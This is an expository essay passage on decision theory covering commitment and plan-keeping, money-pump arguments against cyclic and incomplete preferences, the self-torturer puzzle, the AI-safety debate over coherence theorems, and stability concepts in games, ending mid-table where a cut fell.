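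Similar behavior can appear without any device. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, an agent must do something exactly once, in one of three periods. Acting in the first period brings no reward and a later cost of 1, acting in the second brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and acting in the third brings a reward of 1 at no cost. A sophisticated agent who gives future rewards and costs half the weight of present ones acts in the first period, because she knows she would otherwise act in the second. She therefore chooses a pure cost over a pure benefit. If the second period were not an option, she would wait for the third. No stable ranking of streams of rewards and costs that always favors more reward and less cost can produce this pattern, although some ranking of whole histories would fit it, as is true of any policy.

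Strotz wondered why people don't use commitment more, given how useful it can be. His answer was that people don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open. To predict whether someone will agree to a binding plan, we need to know how she weighs the risk of giving in to temptation against the risk of being stuck with the plan.

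### Can an agent just keep to its plan?

A resolute agent doesn't need ropes or penalties to keep to its plan. Philosophers disagree about whether resoluteness is rational when it means acting against one's preferences at the time. Michael Bratman argues that it can be, partly because people who give in to temptation can expect to regret it. McClennen and David Gauthier go further, holding that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves it best overall, even if this sometimes requires an act that isn't the best one for it.

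Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this view. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon, drinking it can't affect whether you have the money. But if you know you won't drink it, you can hardly intend to, so you won't get the money. According to Gauthier and McClennen, you should form the plan and then drink. Many philosophers find this absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is much wider agreement about resisting ordinary temptation.

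Even without deciding what would be rational, a forecaster has to find out whether the agent keeps its resolutions. The agent's preferences won't settle this, since a resolute agent and a naive one may adopt the same plan for the same reasons. Its record of carrying out earlier plans is better evidence.

### Plans that involve chance

Agents that violate independence, as many people do in Allais's choices with 100 tickets, can also abandon a plan even without any bias towards the present. Lotito describes how Howard Raiffa recast choices like these in two stages. Suppose the agent first learns whether its ticket is among the first 34. If it isn't, the agent gets $2,400 in one version and nothing in the other. If it is, the agent can have $2,400 for certain, or take a gamble that pays $2,500 unless it holds ticket 1. Before the draw, an agent with Allais's preferences plans to take the sure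 money in the first version and to gamble in the second. But once it knows that it holds one of the first 34 tickets, it faces the same choice in both versions. If it considers only that choice, it will choose the same way in both and break one of its plans.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, developed a general argument of this kind. He requires that the agent treat the rest of a decision tree as it would treat a fresh tree with the same contents. He also requires that it choose the same consequences from the same available set, however the tree arranges the decisions. Independence then follows:

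1. Suppose the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M in a single choice.
2. Put that choice after a chance event. With probability p the agent gets to choose between L and M, and otherwise it gets a third lottery, N.
3. If the agent gets to choose, what remains is the original choice, so it picks L. Its behavior in the whole tree amounts to L with probability p and N otherwise.
4. Now make it choose before the chance event. The same two overall lotteries are available, so it must again prefer the mixture of L and N to the mixture of M and N. This is what independence requires.

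Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, rather than over bad luck. In an example from Savage, a man buying a car adds a radio for $93.85 because the cost seems trivial next to the car's price, although he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that preferences can keep an agent from such mistakes in every finite decision tree only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. He needs further assumptions, including continuity, to derive expected utility.

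Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected to the requirement that the agent ignore branches of the tree that can no longer happen. He argued that if an agent violates independence, risks it has already borne may still affect what it wants next. With the tickets, gambling raises the overall chance of getting nothing from 0 to 1% in one case and from 66% to 67% in the other. An agent that still judges its options as parts of the original lottery after the draw can see these as different choices, and will then carry out both plans. McClennen's resolute agent can also carry out both, by sticking to what it decided at the start.

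A defender of independence could answer that if past risks matter, they belong in the description of the outcomes. Hammond treats the feeling of regret this way. Getting nothing after passing up a sure $2,400 would then be a different outcome from getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail, and Allais's choices would no longer violate independence. The drawback, as with adding memories to world states, is that less behavior could then count as a violation.

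Machina seems right that keeping to a plan doesn't by itself require independence. Hammond's proof also assumes that the agent disregards what might have happened, and an agent that cares about risk for its own sake has no obvious reason to accept that. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues similarly that if an agent values its prospects in their own right, and not only for the outcomes they may lead to, its behavior in these trees can't show that it is irrational.

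The disagreement suggests a test, which is to let an agent with Allais's preferences reach the second stage in both versions of the ticket problem. If it makes the same choice in both, it is ignoring the lost branches, and it will have broken one of its plans unless it foresaw this and planned around it. If it takes the sure money in one and gambles in the other, we need to know both its current options and the risks it has already run to predict its choice.

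## Cyclic and incomplete preferences

An agent with Allais's preferences can still compare any two lotteries, and its preferences don't form a cycle. Other agents may have cyclic preferences or be unable to rank some pairs of alternatives. No utility function represents such preferences, so we can't predict a choice by finding the option with the highest utility.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of cyclic preferences, set in 1955. A professor can have one of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an assistant professorship at $6,000, and C is an associate professorship at $5,500. He prefers B to A because it pays much more. He prefers C to B, and A to C, because each time he gains prestige for only slightly less money. He starts with A, and the dean charges him $20 to swap it for B, $20 to swap B for C, and $20 to swap C for A. He ends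 up with A again and $60 less.

Sensible comparisons can also produce cyclic preferences. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, A, B and C, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She prefers one box to another if it looks better in one color and the same in the other two. Some shades are too close for her to tell apart. She sees a difference in the reds only between A and C, and prefers A's. She sees a difference in the blues only between A and B, and prefers B's. She sees a difference in the greens only between B and C, and prefers C's. She therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

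### The standard money pump

Suppose that in the standard money pump, the agent pays a fee only for the last trade. Let A− be A minus this small fee. The agent prefers B to A, C to B and A− to C. It also prefers A to A− and B to A−. It starts with A and knows that it will get up to three offers, first to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A−. If it refuses one, the offers stop.

A one-step improver accepts all three offers, because each gives it something it prefers to what it has. It ends up paying for A, which it could have kept for free. A sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices, works backwards from the last offer:

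| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (A− for C) | A− | C | Accept |
| Second (C for B) | A−, because it would accept the third offer | B | Refuse |
| First (B for A) | B, because it would refuse the second offer | A | Accept |

It takes B and stops, so it pays nothing and ends up with something it prefers to A.

A naive agent, which aims for the best result without asking whether it will keep to its plan, has no best result to aim for, because each of the four possible results is worse than one of the others. Gustafsson considers a looser rule that rejects an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. This rule rejects A−, because A beats both A− and C, the only option that A− beats. The naive agent may therefore plan to stop at C. But once it has C, it can choose only between C and A−, and it prefers A−, so it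 pays the fee.

The argument shows something about the agent's preferences only if the agent knows about the offers in advance, because anyone can lose money to someone who knows more than they do.

### Pumps that catch foresight

Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even on a sophisticated agent, although many philosophers had thought that foresight was enough to protect an agent with cyclic preferences. The pump has three rounds, and it works because the exploiter repeats any refused offer in the next round. The agent ends up with A if it never trades, B if it trades once, C if it trades twice and A− if it trades three times.

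In the third round the agent accepts whatever it is offered, because it prefers the new item to the one it has. In the second round it has either A or B. If it has B, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to C. If it has A, accepting leads to C and refusing leads to B. It prefers the result of accepting in both cases, so it accepts. In the first round, accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to C, so the agent accepts, trades three times in total, and pays the fee. Refusing in any round only reduces the number of trades by one, and the agent always prefers the result of the extra trade.

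*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) points out a weakness in this argument. To decide on the first offer, the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing. But according to the argument, refusing would be a mistake, and an agent that has made one mistake might expect to make more. If it doubts its later choices, it may have no reason to accept the first offer.

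Their own pump avoids the problem by putting the fee in the first offer. The agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the process. The first offer is to pay the fee and keep A. If the agent refuses, it can swap A for C. If it refuses that too, it can swap A for B. If it refuses all three offers, it keeps A for free.

At the third offer the agent would take B, which it prefers to A. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between C and B, so it would take C. At the first offer it is choosing between A− and C, so it pays the fee.

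This argument assumes only that the agent remains rational, and trusts itself to do so, as long as it hasn't made a mistake. Suppose it could refuse the first two offers without making a mistake. It would then take B at the third. But it prefers C to B, so refusing the second offer would have been a mistake. If it had refused the first offer without making a mistake, it would therefore take C at the second. But it prefers A− to C, so refusing the first offer would also have been a mistake.

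A one-step improver does better here than the sophisticated agent. It refuses to pay for what it already has, refuses C because it prefers A, and then takes B. The table shows where each agent ends up in the three pumps. It also includes a resolute agent, which chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it.

| Pump | One-step improver | Sophisticated agent | Resolute agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A− | B | A, B or C, as planned |
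| Repeated offers | A− | A− | A, B or C, as planned |
| Fee first | B | A− | A, B or C, as planned |

All three agents have the same cyclic preferences, so to predict which of them will pay, we also need to know how each agent chooses and how the exploiter arranges the offers.

If a difference of one cent never reverses any of the agent's preferences, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can extend their pump to take more than a million dollars from the agent. The last offer is B for one cent, the one before it is C for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first offer, which is A for $1,000,000.02. The agent prefers each offer to the one after it, so it accepts the first.

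A loop can also make an agent miss a gain. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes an agent that has A and can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A+, which is A plus a little money. Refusing any swap ends the process. The agent prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A+, but also A+ to A. It foresees that it would refuse the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with B. It prefers C, so it would refuse the second swap too. Accepting the first would therefore leave it with C, so it refuses and keeps A, without the extra money. A planner with an ordinary ranking that put A+ first would have made all three swaps.

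### Does paying prove that the loop is irrational?

Gustafsson argues that the possibility of a money pump shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free, and that an agent's choice should depend only on the options it still has. He also assumes that if preferences force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He doesn't claim that agents are likely to meet a money pump, so an agent with cyclic preferences may never lose anything to one.

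The resolute agent avoids exploitation because it takes account of a plan it made earlier. Suppose it plans to keep A when the exploiter asks for the fee first. At the last offer, it can still swap A for B, which it prefers, and Gustafsson asks why it would refuse. If it still prefers B, refusing goes against its own preferences. If making the plan changed its preferences, it has avoided exploitation by giving up its cyclic preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them. If it now cares about keeping to the plan, he thinks it has no good reason to, because the plan's original purpose no longer matters once the earlier offers are gone.

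Rabinowicz agrees that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, but concludes that an agent that can't control its later choices may lose money even though each choice is rational when made. He compares such an agent to a married couple who own everything jointly and can each trade without asking the other. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. An exploiter can get her to swap A for B, him to swap B for C, and her to pay to swap C for A. The couple lose money even though neither spouse has cyclic preferences.

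The comparison isn't perfect, because the spouses disagree with each other, while an agent with a loop has the same preferences at every offer. Still, Rabinowicz seems right that how the loop arose matters too. The woman with the ornaments has a clear reason for each of her three preferences, and she can't work out which one to give up just from the fact that someone could exploit her.

Rabinowicz adds that resoluteness works only if the agent can choose an option when all of them are available at once. He calls a loop benign if the agent can do this and vicious if it can't. The ornament buyer's loop might be benign, since the buyer might be happy to take any of the three boxes. In a vicious loop, the agent rejects every option because another is better, so it has no plan to stick to.

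### Is going round a loop bad in itself?

*A confusion about preference orderings* raises a more basic objection. Because a world state includes everything the agent cares about, an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A is back where it started. Even if it has done this 10,000 times, it doesn't care about the number of rounds, since otherwise that number would be part of the state. So the agent has lost nothing by its own standards.

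The loop seems harmful because we imagine the agent paying for each move. But if the agent cares about money, "A with $10" and "A with $7" are different states, so the path never returns to its start. The harm depends on the agent being unable, in its world, to get from "A with $7" back to "A with $10" for free. If it could, it could go round forever and lose nothing.

The post then argues that a planner would notice this and avoid the pump, so the problem is the assumption that the agent can't plan. That is true of the standard pump. But the later pumps work on an agent that plans by predicting its own choices, and the pump that charges its fee first works only on an agent that looks ahead. A footnote in the post suggests that the real trouble with loops may be that they leave a planner with no clear goal. This seems a better objection, and it fits the naive agent's difficulty in finding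 a best result.

Some commenters replied that the objection depends on treating the options as states that the agent passes through. Someone may want to travel from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back to Chicago, forever, which may be wasteful but isn't contradictory. But no plan can satisfy someone who, whatever state of the world is planned for a particular future date, wants a different one.

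One commenter illustrated this with tickets for shirts. A woman has a ticket that entitles her to a red shirt next Monday. For that day she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. She swaps her ticket for a yellow one, swaps that for a green one, and pays $1 to swap that for a red one. She will wear a red shirt on Monday, as she would have without trading, but she has $1 less. She hasn't worn any of the shirts yet, so she hasn't enjoyed any variety in return for the dollar.

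This reply works as long as she cares only about her money and what she wears on Monday. If she also enjoys trading tickets, the trades may be worth a dollar to her. Gustafsson tries to rule out such explanations by treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference, but someone predicting an agent's behavior can't ignore its irrational concerns.

### The self-torturer

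Preferences can lead an agent to a bad outcome even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man wearing a device that gives him a constant electric current. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and each increase is too small for him to feel. In White's (2017) version, he gets $10,000 each time he moves up one setting, and he can never move back down. At every setting he would rather go one higher, because he would feel no worse and have another $10,000. But at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to turn the device off.

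A one-step improver goes all the way to 1,000, even though he would then rather have stayed at 0. Unlike the victim of a money pump, he never returns to where he started, and he receives a great deal of money in exchange for his pain.

A sophisticated man's choice depends on how he compares settings that are further apart. Suppose he prefers the lower of two settings only if they are at least 300 apart. He would stop at 700, because he would otherwise go on to 1,000. Continuing from any setting between 400 and 700 would therefore take him to 700, so he would stop at 400 but continue from 401. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 100. Starting from 0, he expects to stop at 100, which he prefers to 0, so he goes there and collects $1 million. This is a good result, but the stopping point depends partly on where the dial ends. If it went up to only 950, he would stop at 50.

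Quinn's own solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will want to go one setting further when he gets there. According to *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (Andreou, 2015), Quinn accepts that the man may then rationally end up with an option he likes less than another he could have had. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues instead that if the man's preferences really form a loop, he should go to 1,000, because he is worse off at each setting than he would be one higher.

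Andreou rejects MacIntosh's reasoning, but she notes that we can't simply say that 1,000 is far below 0 in the man's ranking, because his preferences form a loop, which has no top or bottom. She distinguishes judging options one at a time from judging them in pairs. Judged on its own, a life at 1,000 may be terrible and a life at 0 may be fine, even if no two neighboring settings seem to differ in this way.

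Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, base their solution on projects with no definite moment of completion, such as living without serious pain. No single step ruins such a project, but enough steps will, so someone with this goal can't judge each step only by comparing it with the next. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that their argument doesn't extend to most vague projects and doesn't work for the self-torturer. He suspects that such cases are versions of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

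Others deny that the man should want every step. If 1,000 steps together do more harm than $10 million can make up for, then on average each step does more than $10,000 worth of harm, so at least some steps are a bad deal. Two settings may not be equally painful even if he can't feel a difference between them. He may be able to tell them apart indirectly, as Gustafsson suggests for cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar. If setting 501 feels worse than setting 400 but setting 500 doesn't, he can detect a difference between 500 and 501.

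This last answer is convincing if the harm of each step can be added up like money, but those who accept the puzzle deny that it can. The answer also concerns what the man ought to prefer. If he does want to take every step, whether he stops still depends on how he makes decisions.

### Gaps in a ranking

An agent's preferences can also fail to be a ranking because some comparisons are missing. Suppose a woman is choosing between a job in an orchestra and a job in a law firm, and she doesn't prefer either one. This could mean she is indifferent or has a gap in her preferences. We can test for a gap by making one option slightly better. If she is indifferent, adding $100 a year to the orchestra's salary should make her prefer the orchestra. But if she still has no preference, she has a gap.

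A gap rules out an ordinary utility function. Let A be the orchestra job, A+ the same job with $100 more, and B the law job. If A and B had the same utility, A+ would have a higher utility than B, and she would prefer it. If A and B had different utilities, she would prefer one of them. She has no preference between B and either version of the orchestra job, so no assignment of single numbers fits her preferences.

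The ranking therefore doesn't determine a unique choice. From a menu of A, A+ and B, we can predict that she won't take A, because A+ is better, but not whether she will take A+ or B. If A+ and B were tied, we couldn't predict her choice between them either, but adding a dollar to one would let us predict it.

Gaps matter more when there are several choices in a row. Suppose she has A, and someone offers her B for it, then A− (the orchestra job with $100 less) for B. She has no preference between A and B or between B and A−, so she might make both swaps and end up with A− when she could have kept A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in a similar case that choices that each seem defensible can fit together very poorly. But her preferences don't require her to make either swap, so an exploiter couldn't rely on her making both. She might also stop at B, which she doesn't consider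 worse than A.

Gustafsson designed another pump that does force an agent with a gap to pay, if it chooses cautiously. His rule is to avoid an option that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. The agent starts with A and gets up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the process:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A, which gives A−.
2. Pay a larger fee and keep A, which gives A−−.
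3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B−, a slightly worse version of B.

The agent has a gap between each version of A and each version of B. At the fourth offer, it might either keep A or take B−. Refusing the third offer might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so the cautious agent takes B. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between A−− and B, and might take either. Refusing the first offer might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything better than A−. So the agent pays the small fee, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

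### Remembering what was turned down

The agent pays in this example because it ignores the options it has already refused. The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a rule that avoids this, under which the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already refused.

With this rule, an agent that has given up A for B won't swap B for A−. In the four-offer pump, it won't take B− after refusing B, or A−− after refusing A−. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. The agent prefers neither A− nor A−− to either of those, so it can refuse to pay. According to Thornley, an agent whose preferences are incomplete but not cyclic can follow the rule without ever acting against its preferences, because the rule only restricts choices that its preferences leave open.

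The agent's behavior now depends on its past. When choosing between B and A−, it takes B if it has turned down A, and might take either if it hasn't. A forecaster who knows all its preferences and current options may still be unable to predict its choice without knowing what it has turned down.

Gustafsson objects that such an agent has no reason to avoid A− once A is no longer available. It then has no preference between A− and B, and its earlier chance to get A is a sunk cost. Thornley answers that he is asking what capable artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires of them. This seems a good answer if the aim is to predict behavior, because an agent can follow the rule without further justification, and the rule keeps it from losing money.

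### Do any theorems force preferences to be complete?

Thornley's rule is part of a larger dispute in AI safety. Many writers in the field have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent risks choosing a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that is better by its own standards. Thornley argues that there are no such theorems. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, takes completeness as an axiom, so it doesn't show whether an agent with incomplete preferences will do badly.

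Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent with incomplete preferences will end up with dominated results, but they need further assumptions, such as that the agent ignores options it has already refused. An agent that follows Thornley's rule has incomplete preferences and still avoids dominated results, so the general claim is false unless we add an assumption that excludes such agents.

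Some critics thought this was mostly a dispute about words, since the existing theorems clearly have some bearing on coherent behavior. One asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Others replied that an agent may have to think for a long time to settle every comparison, and that if it settles them carelessly it may create a cycle, which would leave it more exposed to exploitation than incomplete preferences did.

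Gustafsson thinks that completeness is less demanding than this suggests. A pocket calculator can find the sum of any two numbers it is given without storing every sum in advance. Similarly, an agent can have complete preferences if it has a method that would rank any two options it compared. An agent with complete preferences therefore doesn't need an impossibly large memory, but having such a method may not always be worth the effort.

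### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. The committee makes only changes that benefit at least one member and harm none. A market works in a similar way, because people trade only when both sides agree, and the market as a whole may have no single utility function.

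Suppose a committee has two members with these utilities:

| Member | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both members prefer A to A−, but they disagree about whether B is better than A and whether it is better than A−. The committee therefore has a gap between B and both versions of A. The first member vetoes a move from A to B, and the second vetoes a move from B to A. The committee therefore keeps whichever it has, which no strict ranking of A and B can explain.

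An exploiter can't lead this committee from A to A−, because no trade lowers any member's utility. The vetoes have much the same effect as Thornley's rule, but the committee only needs to know what it has now, not what it refused earlier.

But Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that vetoes can make the members miss out on gains they could share. Suppose a fair coin toss will decide which of two changes becomes available. The change on heads would raise the first member's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and the change on tails would raise the second's by 3 and lower the first's by 1. If each member keeps its veto, the committee will reject whichever change comes up. If they agree before the toss to accept either change, each has an expected gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If they make enough agreements like this, the committee will begin to act like a single agent that maximizes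 a weighted sum of their utilities, and the gaps in its preferences will close.

This is a better reason than the money pumps to expect complete preferences, because it doesn't require an exploiter and the members themselves want the change. But the agreement is worth making only if they can enforce it, since the second member would like its veto back once the coin lands on heads. A committee that can't bind its members will keep its incomplete preferences, even if every member would have been better off with complete ones.

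## When other agents also move the world

The members of Wentworth's committee can veto each other's changes, but most agents that share a world can't. Each has its own ranking of the same states and can make some moves without the others' consent, so a move that one agent prefers may lead to a state that another ranks lower. As a result, the world can cycle through the same states or settle in one that every agent ranks below the starting point, even if every agent has an ordinary ranking and only makes moves that it ranks as improvements.

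### Improvement paths

Game theorists call the agents "players" and their possible courses of action "strategies". A state specifies which strategy each player is using. An improvement path is a sequence of states in which one player at a time switches to a strategy it prefers, given what the others are doing. The path ends only in a pure Nash equilibrium, a state where no player can do better by switching alone.

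Each player on such a path is a one-step improver. An improver acting alone can't return to a state it has left, but two improvers can because one player's move may lower the other's utility. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both show heads, the second player switches to tails. The first then switches to tails, the second to heads, and the first to heads, which returns them to the starting state.

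Neither player has cyclic preferences, but the pair would seem to have them if we mistook the two players for a single agent. The same is true of the married couple who traded their joint property in a loop.

### Games that must come to rest

*Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2019) recounts that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley identified the finite games in which every improvement path ends. These are the games with a potential, a number for each state that rises whenever a player improves its position by switching. Because the potential rises at every step, an improvement path can't visit a state twice, so it must reach an equilibrium. Conversely, if every improvement path ends, we can set each state's potential to minus the length of the longest improvement path that starts there.

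The best-known examples are congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources that get slower as more players use them. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, give an example with three players, whom we can think of as drivers going from S to T. They can go through X, through Y, or through X and then Y. The delay on each road depends on how many of them use it:

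| Road | One driver | Two drivers | Three drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

At first Ann goes through X and then Y, Ben goes through X, and Cara goes through Y. To get the potential, we add up each road's delays for one driver, two drivers and so on, up to the number now using it. For example, the road from S to X has two drivers, so it contributes 2 + 3 = 5. Drivers want short delays, so this potential falls with each improvement instead of rising.

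| State | Ann's delay | Ben's delay | Cara's delay | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| Cara switches to the route through X | 7 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Ann switches to the route through Y | 5 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

Cara saves 1 and the potential falls by 1, then Ann saves 2 and it falls by 2. The amounts always match, because a driver who switches roads subtracts her delay on the old road from the potential and adds her delay on the new one. After Ann's switch, nobody can save time by switching alone. The potential can fall without the drivers doing better as a group. Cara's switch lowered it but left the total delay at 23.

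A potential doesn't have to change by exactly as much as a player gains, as long as it always changes in the same direction. Fabrikant and colleagues describe a game in which people choose between two parties and want to be with their friends and away from their enemies. If all feelings are mutual, the game has a potential, so the switching must eventually stop. If they aren't, the switching can go on forever, as in matching pennies, where one player wants to be with the other, who wants to get away.

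### When the resting point is bad for everyone

*Non-Cooperative Stability Definitions for Strategic Analysis of Generic Water Resources Conflicts* (Madani and Hipel, 2011) describes two farmers who share an aquifer and can each pump at a low or a high rate. In each cell of the table, the first number is farmer 1's utility and the second is farmer 2's. The numbers show only how each farmer ranks the outcomes.

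| | Farmer 2 pumps low | Farmer 2 pumps high |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer 1 pumps low | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Farmer 1 pumps high | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, where pumping low is cooperating and pumping high is defecting. Each farmer prefers to pump high whatever the other does. The number of farmers who pump high is therefore a potential, and every improvement path ends with both pumping high, even though each would prefer that both pump low.

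### How long it takes, and what can upset it

A path that is guaranteed to end can still be very long. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that some congestion games have states from which even the shortest improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long in the size of the game. They also showed that finding an equilibrium that the players could reach from a given state is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe no program can do it quickly in general. If all the drivers have the same start and destination, a program can quickly find an equilibrium, but the drivers may still take exponentially many steps to reach one, even if each always switches to the best available route.

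Le Roux (2014) points out in *On terminating improvement in two-player games* that many games have this guarantee only by chance, and that changing a single payoff may remove it. For example, if both players won in matching pennies when both coins showed heads, every improvement path would end at two heads. Without that extra payoff for the second player, the players would cycle forever.

In some games that can cycle, it is still possible to reach an equilibrium from any state by a suitable choice of improvements. Game theorists call these games weakly acyclic. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) proves that they include every finite game in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Its example of a loop has the structure of the farmers' problem. Suppose farmer 1 chooses a rate first, and farmer 2 has a rule for responding:

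1. Farmer 1 pumps high, and farmer 2's rule is to do the opposite. Their utilities are 4 and 1.
2. Farmer 2 changes the rule to copying farmer 1, which gives 2 and 2.
3. Farmer 1 switches to the low rate, which gives 3 and 3.
4. Farmer 2 goes back to doing the opposite, which gives 1 and 4.
5. Farmer 1 switches to the high rate, and they are back at the first step.

At the fourth step, farmer 2 could instead have adopted the rule of always pumping high, which is just as good for him at that moment. Farmer 1 would then have switched to the high rate, and neither would have had a reason to change again. Farmer 2's ranking doesn't determine which of the two equally good rules he chooses, so it doesn't determine whether the farmers stop changing.

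### Expecting an answer

An improver who pumps more today ignores what the neighbor will do next. *The graph model for conflicts* (Kilgour, Hipel and Fang, 1987) introduced the graph model for conflict resolution, which lets an analyst vary how far ahead the players look. The analyst lists the players, the states, the moves each player controls, and each player's ranking of the states. Moves can be one-way, and the rankings don't need numerical utilities.

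The analyst takes each state in turn and asks whether each player would leave it. The state is an equilibrium if every player would stay. The four basic tests for staying are these:

- Nash stability: the player has no move to a state it prefers.
- General metarationality: after any such move, the others could respond by moving to a state that the player likes no better than the original one.
- Symmetric metarationality: the others could respond in this way, and the player couldn't then escape to a state it prefers to the original one.
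- Sequential stability: the others could respond in this way with moves that are improvements for themselves.

If both farmers pump high, neither can improve by switching alone, so this state passes all four tests. If both pump low, farmer 1 can raise his utility from 3 to 4 by pumping high, so the state isn't Nash stable. But farmer 2 would then pump high as well, raising his own utility from 1 to 2 and leaving farmer 1 with 2. A farmer who expects this response keeps pumping low, so the state is sequentially stable. It is also symmetrically metarational, because farmer 1's only possible reply would be to cut back alone, which would leave him with 1. The two states in which only one farmer pumps high fail all four tests, because the farmer pumping low gains by switching and any response by the other would help him further.

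The tests can give different results when punishing a move would also hurt the punisher. In Madani and Hipel's simplified model of a dispute between Iran and Afghanistan over the Hirmand River, each country can pay or refuse to pay. If both pay, each has a utility of 3. If only one pays, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither pays, each gets 1. Suppose both are paying and Iran stops. Afghanistan could punish Iran by stopping too, but its own utility would fall from 2 to 1. Payment by both therefore passes the tests for general and symmetric metarationality but fails the test for sequential stability. To predict whether it will last, we need to know whether each country believes that the other would hurt itself to punish a refusal.

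Two other tests let a player accept a temporary loss. In limited-move stability, the analyst draws a tree of h alternating moves and works backwards from the end, as a sophisticated agent does with its own later choices. Non-myopic stability removes the limit on h but stops the tree if it returns to the original state.

| Test | Moves considered | Would others hurt themselves to block a move? | Would the player accept a temporary loss? | Stable states in the prisoner's dilemma |
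|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | Not considered | No | Both high |
| General metarationality | 2 | Yes | No | Both low, both high |
| Symmetric metarationality | 3 | Yes | No | Both low, both high |
| Sequential | 2 | No | No | Both low, both high |
| Limited-move, with h of at least 2 | h | Only if it pays off later | Yes | Both low, both high |
| Non-myopic | No limit | Only if it pays off later | Yes | Both low, both high |

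Even with unlimited foresight, farmers who start at mutual high pumping stay there. If farmer 2 cut back first, farmer 1 would have a utility of 4 and no reason to cut back too. The prediction therefore depends on the state they start in.

A player needs to know only its own ranking for the first three tests, but everyone's for the others. None of the four basic tests needs the rankings to be transitive. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that every Nash stable state passes the other three basic tests and that every state that passes any of the four is generally metarational. These relations hold even if preferences contain loops or gaps.

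### Relying on others to finish the job

Suppose the agent in A, which ranks C above A and A above B, can still move from A to B, but only a second agent can move the world from B to C. The first agent now has to predict the second's choice. If it knows that the second agent prefers C to B, a farsighted first agent goes to B and waits. If it isn't sure of the second agent's ranking, it faces the same gamble between C and B as before, except that the outcome depends on the second agent's choice instead of chance.

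The economist John Harsanyi argued in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* (1974) that existing theory neglected indirect routes between states. In the now-standard version of his idea, state B farsightedly dominates state A if a chain of moves leads from A to B and everyone who moves prefers B to the state they moved from, whether or not they prefer the next state. A set of states is a farsighted stable set if no member farsightedly dominates another and every state outside the set is farsightedly dominated by at least one member.

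This makes the players optimistic, because one favorable chain is enough to make them leave. Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* proposes a pessimistic alternative, the largest consistent set. A state belongs to this set if every move away from it might lead to some state in the set that at least one of the movers doesn't prefer to the original.

*Rational expectations and farsighted stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2017) shows that both kinds of expectation can give the wrong answer. In our version of its example, the second agent can move the world from B to either C or D, and the world then stays there. The first agent ranks D below A, and the second prefers both C and D to B.

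| The second agent's favorite | What a well-informed first agent does | Farsighted stable set | Largest consistent set |
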